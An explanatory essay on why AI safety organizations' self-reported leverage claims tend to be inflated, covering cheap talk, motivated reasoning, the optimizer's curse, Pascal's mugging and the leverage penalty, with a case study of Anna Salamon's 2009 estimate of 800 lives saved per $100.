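# Incentives to inflate self-reported leverage in AI safety fundraising and advocacy

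## What a claim of leverage is and why it tends to be high

Organizations that work to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence depend heavily on donations and grants. Some do technical research, while others train people for careers in the field or lobby governments. They compete for money with one another and with very different charities, such as those that hand out mosquito nets. Donors who want to do as much good as possible usually compare charities by their leverage, which is how much one more dollar or hour of support changes an outcome. In a fundraising appeal, the Singularity Institute (2011), an early AI safety nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted its donor Peter Thiel asking, "Where can a small amount make a big difference?"

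The person best placed to estimate an organization's leverage is usually the person asking for the money. An estimate of leverage is self-reported when it comes from whoever would receive the support. Such an estimate may well be accurate, but the organization gains when donors believe a high figure. There are three reasons to expect the figures donors see to be too high, only one of which involves dishonesty.

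### The parts of a claim

A typical claim multiplies four quantities. The values below are invented, for an organization with a budget of $1 million.

| Factor | Example value | What a donor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the danger is real | 10% | Expert surveys and published arguments, which do not depend on the applicant |
| Chance that the organization's work prevents the catastrophe, if the danger is real | 1 in 10,000 | Papers, meetings and draft bills, but hardly the step from these to a prevented catastrophe |
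| Share that would not have happened anyway | 50% | Partly: the donor can question the people whom the organization says it influenced |
| Stakes | 8 billion lives | Today's population; how much future people count is a moral question the donor can answer alone |

The product is 40,000 lives in expectation, or one life for every $25. The third row turns a gross figure into counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organization. Doubling each of the first three values lowers the cost per life from $25 to about $3, and none of the new inputs looks outrageous. If the applicant also counts future generations, the stakes have no obvious limit, and the appeal begins to resemble Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger wins any expected-value calculation by promising a large enough payoff.

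Even the $25 is an average over the whole budget, but leverage is about what the next dollar adds. An organization whose first million pays for its one excellent researcher may have much less use for a second. A donor who treats the average as the leverage will usually overestimate it.

Economic theory has two standard models of what an interested party says. In one, the listener can verify every statement, so the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. In the other, the speaker can lie freely. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the extremes of a continuum, and a claim of leverage has parts near both ends. A count of published papers is easy to verify, but the second factor is not. A donor who knows the other three factors to within 10% still knows very little about the product of all four if the second could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million.

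### Deliberate overstatement and cheap talk

A message is cheap talk when it is as easy to send if it is false as if it is true. Suppose that 100 organizations apply to one donor, and that ninety have leverage 1 and ten have leverage 10. Each applicant knows its own leverage, while the donor knows only the mix and gives more to applicants that seem to have more. If applicants can exaggerate without effort or penalty, all 100 claim 10, though only ten are telling the truth. The average leverage behind the claim is (90 × 1 + 10 × 10) / 100 = 1.9, which the donor could already calculate from the mix.

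The donor's natural response is to apply a discount, which lowers a claimed figure before the donor acts on it. Since real leverage averages 1.9 among applicants who claim 10, the donor multiplies every claim by 0.19, which is exactly right on average. But an applicant that truthfully claims 1 is then credited with 0.19, less than a fifth of its real leverage and a tenth of what an identical organization gets by claiming 10. The ten applicants with real leverage of 10 are also credited with only 19% of it. Only the exaggerators gain, because the donor values them at nearly twice their real leverage.

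A more careful donor could cut claims of 10 to 1.9 and take claims of 1 at face value. That is fairer to the honest applicant, but 1.9 is still more than 1, so applicants are still tempted to claim 10. A fixed discount also gives applicants a reason to inflate their claims further to offset it. Under the 19% rule, an organization that wants credit for 10 could claim about 53. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant, Sally, who does the same when her employer subtracts a set amount from whatever ability she claims.

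Sally's case also shows when cheap talk works. If she would enjoy a demanding job only when she is able enough to do it, the employer can simply ask her. The employer learns nothing from her answer if she wants the job regardless because it pays better. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between, where the speaker wants the listener to think only somewhat better of her than the truth warrants.

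In a simple version of their model, leverage can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and each applicant would most like the donor to believe a figure 1 point above the truth. Exact claims are then worthless, because every applicant adds a point. But two rough messages, "below 3" and "above 3", are still credible. The donor takes each to mean the average of its range, which is 1.5 for "below 3" and 6.5 for "above 3". An applicant at 2 would like the donor to believe 3. Claiming "above 3" would make the donor believe 6.5, which is further from 3 than 1.5 is, so the applicant tells the truth. Once applicants want the donor to believe a figure 2.5 points or more above the truth, even the rough messages are no longer credible.

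How much a donor can learn from an appeal therefore depends on how far the donor and the organization want the same thing. An AI safety organization that really fears the same catastrophe as its donor should prefer that a much better organization get the money, which is a reason to expect its appeal to be somewhat informative. Farrell and Rabin also note that people lie less than game theory suggests they should. But senior academics admitted to Chubb and Watermeyer, in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, that they embellish the future impact of their work in grant applications. In *Response to Criticism* (2017), Constantin restated her view that effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding, does not value honesty enough. Her evidence was comments from forums and Facebook and her reading of the attitude behind them, which is weak support for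 any view of how often organizations misstate their own figures.

### Sincere belief that follows self-interest

Many inflated claims probably come from people who believe them. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) tested whether arguing for a position changes what the arguer thinks. They surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organizers assign sides at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, debaters were already more inclined to believe facts that suited their side, and more confident that it would win in other rooms. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The assigned side had only a weak effect on how debaters divided money between charities. Neither an hour of listening to the opposition nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers closed the gap between the two sides.

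Those debaters had not chosen their positions and had held them for only fifteen minutes. A founder who has argued for their organization for ten years is under more pressure, though the experiment cannot show how much more. The experiment is also not a reason for a donor to assume an enormous bias, since the effects were only about a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies.

Linchuan Zhang, then at the research organization Rethink Priorities, retells a story in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (2021) that shows how this bias gets into a calculation. In the 1990s a consultant wrote a cost-effectiveness analysis for a startup with a new medical device. The company paid well and never pressed for a particular result. About a decade after the work ended, the consultant reread the article and found small choices in the device's favor at almost every step.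 The consultant had noticed none of them at the time, and the peer reviewers had missed them because each estimate was reasonable by itself. Small errors like these compound. If ten inputs are multiplied together and each is 10% too high, the result is about 2.6 times what it should be.

Zhang suspects something similar in effective altruist organizations, which rarely if ever conclude in their internal evaluations that the work was not worth the money. Zhang concedes that this would also happen if the work were unusually good, and the post is labeled "half-baked at best". The theoretical case is stronger than the evidence Zhang could find.

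### Selection and the optimizer's curse

Even if every applicant is honest and unbiased, the claims that reach a donor can still be too high, because they have been selected before the donor sees them.

Part of the sorting happens when people choose where to work. In Zhang's cryptocurrency example, most startups make sense only if bitcoin rises at least fivefold, so the people who found them are the ones who expect it to. Even if the average opinion of bitcoin were accurate, the average founder's opinion would be far too optimistic. Similarly, people who think an organization's approach is hopeless seldom join it and write its grant proposals.

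Donors also select for overestimates when they choose the charity with the highest estimate. Suppose three charities each save exactly 100 lives per million dollars, and an evaluator's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 50 or 150. Every estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three will be 150 unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight. The donor therefore expects an average of 7/8 × 150 + 1/8 × 50 = 137.5 lives per million dollars from the chosen charity, which actually saves 100.

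Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). With three equally good options and normally distributed errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 of the errors' standard deviation. Luke Muehlhauser quotes a figure of about twice the standard deviation for 30 options in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than the original paper reported. For true values one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler corrected the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 in 2007.

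The option with the highest estimate may still be the right choice. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the overly optimistic estimate, and likens it to the winner's curse in auctions. But the choice is less likely to be right when some estimates have much larger errors than others. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated 30 interventions whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. When every estimate had an error of 50, the highest estimate was typically about 25% too high. Then titotal made half the interventions "speculative", no better on average but with errors of 200. A speculative option had the highest estimate 93% of the time and was usually the wrong pick. A donor who ignored the speculative half would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

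Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward a starting guess, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisier. If the starting guess is zero, the donor multiplies the estimate by

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true effects)²).

In titotal's model this comes to 0.8 for the well-grounded interventions and 0.2 for the speculative ones.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* thought the curse might apply to AI safety research, since the value of such research is far more uncertain than the short-term benefit of handing out cash. But the right multiplier depends on the ratio of the spread of true effects to the spread of estimation errors. If the true effects of AI safety projects are also four times as spread out, because a few matter enormously and most do nothing, the multiplier goes back up to 0.8. Believers in high leverage think roughly this,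 but measurement can't settle it because an evaluator never sees the true effects. In the discussion of titotal's post, a commenter from Coefficient Giving, one of the biggest funders of AI safety work, called the curse an issue there too and gave it as one reason to spread money across different worldviews.

### Why AI risk is an extreme setting

Researchers can compare deaths in villages that received mosquito nets with deaths in villages that did not, so inflated claims about nets are eventually checked against death counts. Claims to have reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe can't be checked this way, because a catastrophe would happen at most once, possibly long after the claim was made, and success would mean that it never happened.

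Suppose an organization says that it cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. The chance that no catastrophe occurs is 90.1% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. Someone who gave the claim even odds, and then saw the whole period of danger pass without a catastrophe, should move from 50% to about 50.03%. A catastrophe would lower the same person's estimate only to about 49.75%, and there might be nobody left to draw the inference. So people who exaggerate have little reason to fear exposure, and people who sincerely believe an inflated claim get no correction. Donors cannot build up the record of past errors they would need to decide how much to discount such claims.

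However, an implausible figure damages credibility, so an applicant that expects disbelief has good reason to name a lower figure than it believes. When readers of the Singularity Institute's 2011 appeal discussed a claim of eight lives saved per dollar, one replied that a rough calculation with such a result "is probably wrong". Another said that the institute would get the money if the claim was true.

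Suppose the donor with 100 applicants rejects every claim above 5. The ten organizations with leverage 10 then claim 5, half their true figure, and the other ninety also claim 5. The applicants' average true leverage is still 1.9. To tell the ten from the ninety, the donor needs a costly signal, which is evidence that is much harder to produce when the claim is false.

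## How a fundraising appeal resembles Pascal's mugging

### The thought experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, introduced the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger claims that our world is a simulation and threatens to use magic powers from outside it to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and the number has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. Someone who decides by multiplying probabilities by stakes can't dismiss the threat just because the stranger is probably lying. The probability that the threat is real would have to be about as small as 3↑↑↑↑3 is large. Yudkowsky imagines a probability with enough zeros after the decimal point to fill a book as long as the Bible. Multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

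The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. The mugger's numbers are finite, so objections to infinity don't help the victim. Yudkowsky was mainly worried about AI design. One formal version of Occam's razor makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is. Because "3↑↑↑↑3" is a very short description of an enormous number, a program that followed the formula literally would pay the mugger, even though a person would dismiss the demand.

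Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that the mugger also would use them to keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is

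1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) = 100 happy days,

for a wallet worth one. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands it over. The same trick beats any fixed probability p, because the mugger only has to promise more than 1/p days.

Pascal's mistake was to name his probability before he heard the promise. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares this to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher one wins, so nobody should agree to go first. Pascal was more careful earlier in the dialogue, when he gave the mugger perhaps one chance in 1,000 of returning 100 livres and a much lower chance of returning 20,000. Baumann notes that the mugger doesn't object to this. *Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification* makes the same point with everyday sums: you might believe a friend who offers to turn your $10 into $20, but you would be more skeptical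 if the friend said $200.

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue with a Pascal who has learned this lesson. He puts the chance of actually getting x promised days of bliss at

1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)),

which is always less than one in x million. The expected gain then stays below a millionth of a day however much the mugger promises. When the mugger brings in accomplices to get around this formula, Pascal switches to one that falls even faster. The mugger asks what justifies the new formula, and Pascal admits that he has no reason for it apart from wanting the offer to come out as a bad one.

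Donors have the same difficulty. Most would agree that a bigger claim deserves more doubt, but would find it much harder to say how much more without working backward from the answer they want.

### What an appeal shares with the mugging

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) presents a version of the mugging without magic. The mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint. He says that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity, and that the brewery that makes this beer also runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine. The laboratory is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance, for a combined probability of one in a quadrillion. But the mugger cites published estimates that about ten quadrillion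 people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early from some other cause. Even if that is 99% likely, the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation, so Pascal buys the pint.

Like Balfour's mugger, an AI safety organization that asks for money supplies the figure that determines whether it gets any, and the donor has to act before anyone can check that figure.

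The organization can also respond to a donor's doubts by raising the stakes. Suppose a donor thinks the chance of success is a thousand times lower than the organization claims. If the appeal counted only the 8 billion people alive today, the organization can switch to Balfour's ten quadrillion future people. This multiplies the stakes by 1.25 million, which more than offsets the lower probability.

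Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, heard this argument at a conference of effective altruists, as he described in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). When he doubted that donations could do much about AI risk, people commonly replied that even a minuscule chance of success would outweigh the fight against global poverty, because 10⁵² people might exist in the future. Matthews answered that this logic could defend just about anything. Matt Ball, who reprinted the passage in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), compared it to his own blog posts against big numbers.

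### Where the comparison breaks down

Bostrom's mugger offers no evidence except a pale face and black clothes. An AI safety organization can point to its own papers and staff, and to published arguments that the danger is real, many of them by people who will receive none of the donor's money. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky complained that people had started to apply the term "Pascal's mugging" to any charity with high stakes, whether or not its chance of success was low, and regretted inventing it. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had used the term against a real charity. Yudkowsky argued that Pascal's wager is a bad argument because the probability is tiny, and that high stakes alone are no reason to suspect a fallacy. The point is correct, though Yudkowsky had an interest in making it, having co-founded an institute that depended on donations to a high-stakes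 cause.

Whether the probability in an appeal is tiny depends partly on whether one measures the effect of the whole budget or of a single donation. The invented organization in the previous section had a 1-in-200,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe with its whole budget of $1 million. If every dollar counts equally, a $100 donation has a 1-in-2-billion chance of doing so, which sounds like the kind of probability found in Pascal's mugging.

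But people often take small probabilities like this seriously. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of pilots who train for emergencies they will probably never face. A pilot who skipped a briefing would very likely be fine, yet few people think that attending it is giving in to Pascal's mugging. Building collapses are also rare, perhaps one per million buildings a year, and each safety measure lowers that rate only slightly. So a donor has no reason to dismiss an appeal just because one donation is unlikely to be decisive. The comparison does not support the figure of 1 in 200,000, however, because engineers get their figures by counting collapsed buildings, and that figure is not based on a similar count.

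The mugger also disappears, while an organization usually asks for money again the next year. Its donors can then check whether it published the research and held the meetings with legislators that it promised. Breaking those promises could damage an established organization's reputation, but this keeps it honest only about the parts of a claim that donors can check.

Organizations have rivals, which is perhaps the most useful difference from Pascal's mugging. Hiller and Hasan defend Pascal with the "many muggers" response, modeled on the old objection that Pascal's wager ignores all the other gods one might offend. If Pascal keeps his wallet, he may still receive some enormous reward from a source that nobody has mentioned. If there are enough such possibilities, he can disregard the mugger's offer, which stands out only because someone made it. Yudkowsky doubts that remote possibilities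 ever cancel exactly, and with stakes as large as the mugger's, even a slight imbalance would determine what Pascal should do.

A donor to AI safety has real alternatives to compare. Suppose one organization says that $1 million would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and another says 1 in a million. If both claims are true, the first is ten times as good, whether the stakes are 8 billion lives or 10⁵². Claiming higher stakes therefore doesn't help an organization compete with others in AI safety. It helps only against charities like those that distribute mosquito nets, whose benefits are smaller and better known. For a donor who has already decided to fund AI safety, the number to check is the claimed reduction in probability.

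### The argument from motive

*Pascal's Mugging Solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to explain why doubt should grow with the size of a claim. If the mugger's argument worked, anyone who wanted money would name the highest number they could think of. So the higher the number, the more likely the speaker chose it only because it is high. Past a certain point, the claim is less believable than if nobody had made it.

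Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. Let "N" mean that a donation would really save N lives, and "claim" mean that the applicant says so. Then

P(N | claim) = P(claim | N) × P(N) / P(claim).

P(N) is the prior, the probability a donor assigns to N before weighing the evidence. P(claim) is the probability that someone would claim N, whether or not it is true. If a donor could count every appeal that claims N, P(N | claim) would be the fraction that are true.

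Suppose that people who make false claims achieve nothing, and that each time N rises tenfold, true claims become ten times rarer while false claims become four times as common, because the people making them like large numbers.

| Lives claimed (N) | True claims | False claims | Probability that the claim is true | N × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 25 | 98% | 9.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
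| 1,000 | 10 | 400 | 2.4% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,600 | 0.06% | 6.2 |

The last column shows how many lives the donor should expect a donation to save. It peaks at a claim of 100 lives, and someone who claims to save 10,000 deserves less money than someone who claims 10. If there were instead 100 false claims at every size, the values would be 9.1, 50, 91 and 99. They would keep rising with the size of the claim but never reach 100.

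A commenter on the post pointed out that a clever mugger would respond by asking the victim to believe in a smaller number. In the table, false claimants would move to the row for 100, where they are most convincing, and so make that row less convincing. If all 2,125 can claim any number they like, they stop moving once no number works better than another, with about 645 false claims of 100, 735 of 1,000 and 744 of 10,000. Every claim above 10 is then worth about 13 lives. This protects the donor from exaggeration, but the donor can no longer distinguish the one applicant who really could save 10,000 lives from the false claimants.

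Another commenter raised a more serious problem. A threat to 3↑↑↑3 people is much more likely to be a lie than a threat to one person, but not 3↑↑↑3 times more likely, because the supply of liars is limited. If one true claim in the table were for Balfour's ten quadrillion lives and all 2,125 false claimants copied it, each claim would still be worth almost 5 trillion lives in expectation. Discounting large claims because they attract liars therefore protects a donor only if true claims also become rarer as N grows, as the table assumed.

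### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason for that assumption in reply to Yudkowsky's original post. If the fate of N people depends on one person's choice, only about one person in N can be the one who chooses. So before seeing any evidence, you should put your chance of being that person at about 1 in N. This rule, called the leverage penalty, lowers the prior probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people it says one person can affect. Since N × 1/N is always 1, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

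The essayist Gwern argues in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that the penalty has to be exactly proportional to the size of the promise. If probability falls more slowly than the promise grows, a mugger can always succeed by promising enough. If it falls faster, the victim becomes inconsistent, and might refuse to pay $20 for one big promise but agree to pay a penny 2,000 times for small promises that add up to the same thing. But Gwern also finds the proportional rule hard to accept. Slowing global warming could affect hundreds of billions of future people, so we would have to start by assuming that humanity's chance of doing anything about it was one in hundreds of billions, which seems far too pessimistic.

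In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky himself objects that the penalty can make a person immune to evidence. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros) for five dollars. The victim applies the penalty and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky, but the victim still refuses, because no experience that fits into a human brain could outweigh a prior of one in a googolplex. Later, a colleague at the victim's physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. The victim rejects them too, because if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, and the choices of people alive now would affect them all.

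Yudkowsky then partly defends the penalty, arguing that at the scale of the universe we can see, it is strict but can be overcome. Suppose the future could hold about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that all of it depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸, the chance of correctly guessing 226 coin flips in a row. Yudkowsky says the eyes take in about a million bits a second, so looking around the room is enough to establish that you are an early human on Earth, unless the world is full of simulated people with similar experiences. To be one of perhaps 10,000 people who make a major contribution to saving the future, you then need only be a one-in-ten-million human. Nearly all of the improbability is in being an early human at all.

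This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the leverage penalty rules out AI safety work altogether, but it is less helpful to a donor judging a particular appeal. Evidence could certainly outweigh odds of ten million to one, but only if it is much more common among organizations that matter than among those that only think they do. Sincere founders and busy offices are common in both groups. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of reasoning because people who class themselves among the self-deluded can dismiss any further evidence as more delusion and never discover that they were right. The objection is fair against someone who reasons no further, but a donor can avoid this problem by saying in advance what evidence would be enough.

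Evidence also changes how the penalty affects the mugger's offer. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is telling the truth, the probability rises from 1/N to a billion/N. Multiplying by N gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars, a figure that depends on the strength of the evidence and not on N. Yudkowsky thought it was probably a bad idea to apply this reasoning to real charities that work on existential risk, and he felt uneasy about someone who pays five dollars while remaining almost certain that it will do no good. Still, he could find no better starting point than a leverage penalty combined with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses.

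In his reply, *Pascal's Muggle Pays* (2017), Zvi Mowshowitz would refuse the mugger at first and pay after the sky opens, without assuming such an extreme prior. At first the mugger can profit by lying, and so can anyone else who hears that the story works, just as real muggers carry guns because people hand money to muggers with guns. Refusing keeps false claimants away, so Mowshowitz can refuse even if he thinks the chance of a genuine offer is much higher than five in a googolplex. Opening the sky costs more than five dollars, so nobody would do it to steal five dollars, and the policy no longer applies. One commenter objected that a real chance of saving a googolplex of lives would outweigh any amount of trouble with future muggers. That is a problem for the policy if the stakes have no limit, but for a donor comparing real charities, the effect on future applicants is a good reason to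 refuse.

Mowshowitz also distinguishes the Bayesian adjustment for how improbable high leverage is from a refusal to reward people for saying larger numbers. A donor can care much more about 20,000 birds than about 2,000 if the numbers come from mathematics that anyone can check, but should not if the pamphlet's designer chose them.

In the table of claims, the leverage penalty belongs in the column of true claims, which shrinks as N grows. The penalty depends on the content of the claim, so it applies even when a donor works out a charity's leverage alone. A discount for motive belongs in the column of false claims. It depends on what the speaker stands to gain, so it should mostly disappear if a rival organization or a skeptic gives the same figure. If a founder gives up a large salary to do the work, the donor has a reason to reduce that discount. But the donor still learns little about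 whether one small organization can change the fate of the world, since the founder may be sincere and wrong.

Confusing the two can also lead a donor to count the same doubt twice. In the table, only one in 41 claims to save 1,000 lives is true. A donor who knew this from experience would already have accounted for both the rarity of high leverage and the temptation to exaggerate, so it would be a mistake to discount the claim again because saving so many lives is inherently improbable.

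### Matthews and Alexander on made-up probabilities

In the same 2015 article, Matthews also attacked the probabilities themselves, calling them "literally just made up". Giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷. With 10⁵² future lives at stake, that would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, making it an excellent donation. Or it might lower the chance by a number with around fifty more zeros after the decimal point, and save only a tiny fraction of one life in expectation. Matthews had no faith that anyone understood the risk well enough to tell which was right.

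The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He agreed that Pascal's mugging is a shaky argument, but said that the AI risk movement doesn't depend on it and doesn't use it very often. This is hard to reconcile with the common response that Matthews had heard at the conference. Alexander's main objection was to the smaller of Matthews's probabilities that a donation to AI safety research would work, which he counted as 10⁻⁶⁶. For comparison, he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off. A meteorite hits him in the air, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, the presidential election ends in a tie between Trump and Sanders, and he turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the probability that Matthews was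 treating as reasonable for the donation.

Alexander argued that even invented numbers have to be remotely believable, because people who can add as many zeros as they need will always confirm what they already thought. He added that astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike, which is far higher than 10⁻⁶⁶. The argument from future generations also applies to asteroids, so people who escape it by adding zeros to their estimate of AI risk still have to answer it for asteroids.

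Alexander was right that 10⁻⁶⁶ is too low to be believable. The leverage penalty does produce probabilities that small, such as Yudkowsky's 10⁻⁶⁸, but only as priors, before one considers any evidence. Reaching 10⁻⁶⁶ would require ignoring nearly everything known about AI and the people working on it. Yet with 10⁵² lives at stake, any probability above 10⁻⁵² saves more than one life in expectation, so every believable probability leads to the same decision. Alexander took this as a sign that the argument is robust, while Matthews found it suspicious because the mugger's argument also succeeds regardless of the evidence.

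The choice of numbers matters much more to a donor who counts only the 8 billion people alive today. If $1,000 lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, it saves eight lives in expectation. If it lowers the risk by one in a trillion, it saves one life for every $125,000, and a charity that saves a life for $5,000 is far better. Neither figure needs a tornado or a meteorite to make it believable, so the donor cannot use Alexander's test to decide which one is right. The organization asking for the $1,000 would prefer the one-in-a-billion figure.

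## The 2009 estimate of 800 lives per $100

### Salamon's calculation

In 2009 Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute estimated that $100 spent on AI risk would save about 800 lives. That is a one-in-a-billion reduction in extinction risk per dollar, a thousand times the leverage in the more generous of the two figures just discussed.

She was speaking at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on future technology that the institute had founded with Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists her talk as "How much it matters to know what matters". The New Atlantis (2009), a journal that covered the conference live, reported that she spent much of it urging people to write down rough estimates before deciding what to do. She said that most people act out of habit or to fill a role. She used AI as her worked example. An audience member later set out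 her four probabilities in a forum post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds an advanced AI, if humanity does not die out first | 80% |
| The AI kills everyone, if it has no safeguards | 80% |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is what saves us | 30% |

The product is a little over 7%. With about 7 billion people alive at the time, that is roughly 490 million lives. Salamon then divided the benefit by the effort and got "something like 800 lives" saved for each half day of work or each $100. A slide behind her showed the same numbers.

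The 7% is the chance that AI would otherwise kill everyone and current work prevents it. The reporter for The New Atlantis guessed that it was the chance of the world ending, but on Salamon's numbers the chance that an AI without safeguards kills everyone is 80% × 80% = 64%. So the 490 million is the expected number of people that current work saves, and the expected number of deaths without safeguards is about nine times as high.

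Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and guesses. She said people should redo it more carefully if the stakes might be high. This is a sensible use of a rough estimate, which can show that a question deserves a month of research even when it is too unreliable to justify a large donation. But she also said that she had discussed the estimate with many people and that "the bargain seems robust". She said the result might be ten times lower if AI improved gradually, known as a soft takeoff, but would still be an unprecedented amount of good for the money. According to The New Atlantis, she closed by saying that people should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

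She was right that a tenfold error would hardly matter. Even if the figure were 40,000 times too high, a donation would still do as much good as one to a charity that saves a life for $5,000. The bargain was therefore robust only if the inputs could not be wrong by more than that.

### Working the figure backward

At 8 lives per dollar, $1 million saves 8 million people, or 1.6% of the 490 million. If every dollar does equal good, about $61 million buys the whole benefit, a seven-percentage-point cut in the chance of human extinction. The half-day figure implies a similar total. Dividing 490 million by 800 gives about 612,000 half days, or some 1,200 years of full-time work, which costs $61 million at $50,000 a year.

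The first three probabilities matter little to this result. Halving all three still gives one life per dollar. The 30% matters far more, because nothing anyone knew in 2009 ruled out a value thousands of times smaller. At 0.03%, saving a life costs $125, and at 0.0003% it costs $12,500, which is more than it costs to save one by handing out mosquito nets. The $61 million is just as uncertain. If making AI safe took $10 billion, the same seven points would cost about $20 a life. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much a given amount of research improves safety, which Salamon's other inputs don't measure.

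To her credit, Salamon counted about 7 billion people and left out future generations, so she did not reach the figure by inflating the stakes. Her 7% chance is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Staff of the institute told Karnofsky (2011) that others might invoke Pascal's mugging on its behalf but that the institute did not. Personal gain is also a poor explanation for the estimate, since her salary was $36,000 a year, according to the interview notes.

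The calculation also leaves out possible harm. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* gives a 20% chance to a world where AI is "conceptually clean", so that researchers can prove things about it, and a 60% chance to one where it is slow and messy. The institute was working on clean AI. If that work helps only in the clean world, its chance of saving humanity falls from 7% to 1.4%, and the estimate falls from 8 lives per dollar to 1.6. In the messy world, the work might even do harm by discouraging the research needed there. One commenter saw no reason why research on clean AI should suppress research on messy AI. Another thought an extra unit of work on clean AI was worth more because most academics already worked on messy AI. The post's author replied that very few of them were trying to make it safe.

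### The figure in the 2011 fundraiser

The institute's 2011 appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, listed achievements that a donor could check, such as seven research papers and help for the philosopher David Chalmers with an article on the singularity. It did not mention eight lives per dollar. Its claim of leverage was that donors could "double your impact", because a group of supporters would match gifts up to a total of $125,000. Matching doubles a donor's impact only if the supporters would otherwise have kept their money, and the appeal did not make clear whether they would have.

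One commenter responded to the estimate with the reply quoted earlier, that such a result is probably wrong. Peter Wildeford, who promised his money if the claim was true, called eight lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot". Three other readers announced donations of $500, $2,000 and $5,100, the last being an entire bank balance. None of them cited the lives-per-dollar figure, and the one who gave $2,000 praised the matching funds, so the comments are weak evidence that the estimate raised any money. One reader doubted a different claim, that the institute's training camp had been "wildly successful", and asked how anyone would know if it had failed.

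One commenter defended the estimate by restating it as a probability. Saving eight lives per dollar is equivalent to about a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction per dollar, so doubling the institute's budget for a year would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting it. The commenter said this did not sound "obviously crazy", but added that an organization did not deserve that much credit merely for claiming to reduce extinction risk. Another commenter had reached a similar estimate without relying on such claims, and thought no credible method could give a result ten or more times lower.

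The two versions describe the same leverage, but 1 in 2,000 sounds modest and eight lives per dollar sounds absurd. Neither reaction is reliable, because few people can intuitively tell 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 2 million. The restatement is still useful because it ties the claim to a budget that a donor can look up. The institute told Karnofsky in February 2011 that it spent about $500,000 a year, which matches the commenter's arithmetic. It also said it had no immediate plans for more funding, though it liked to keep a surplus for opportunities and might one day need several million dollars a year to build a safe AI. Doubling its budget that year would probably not have doubled its work. The commenter had set aside diminishing returns, which could have been steep in this case.

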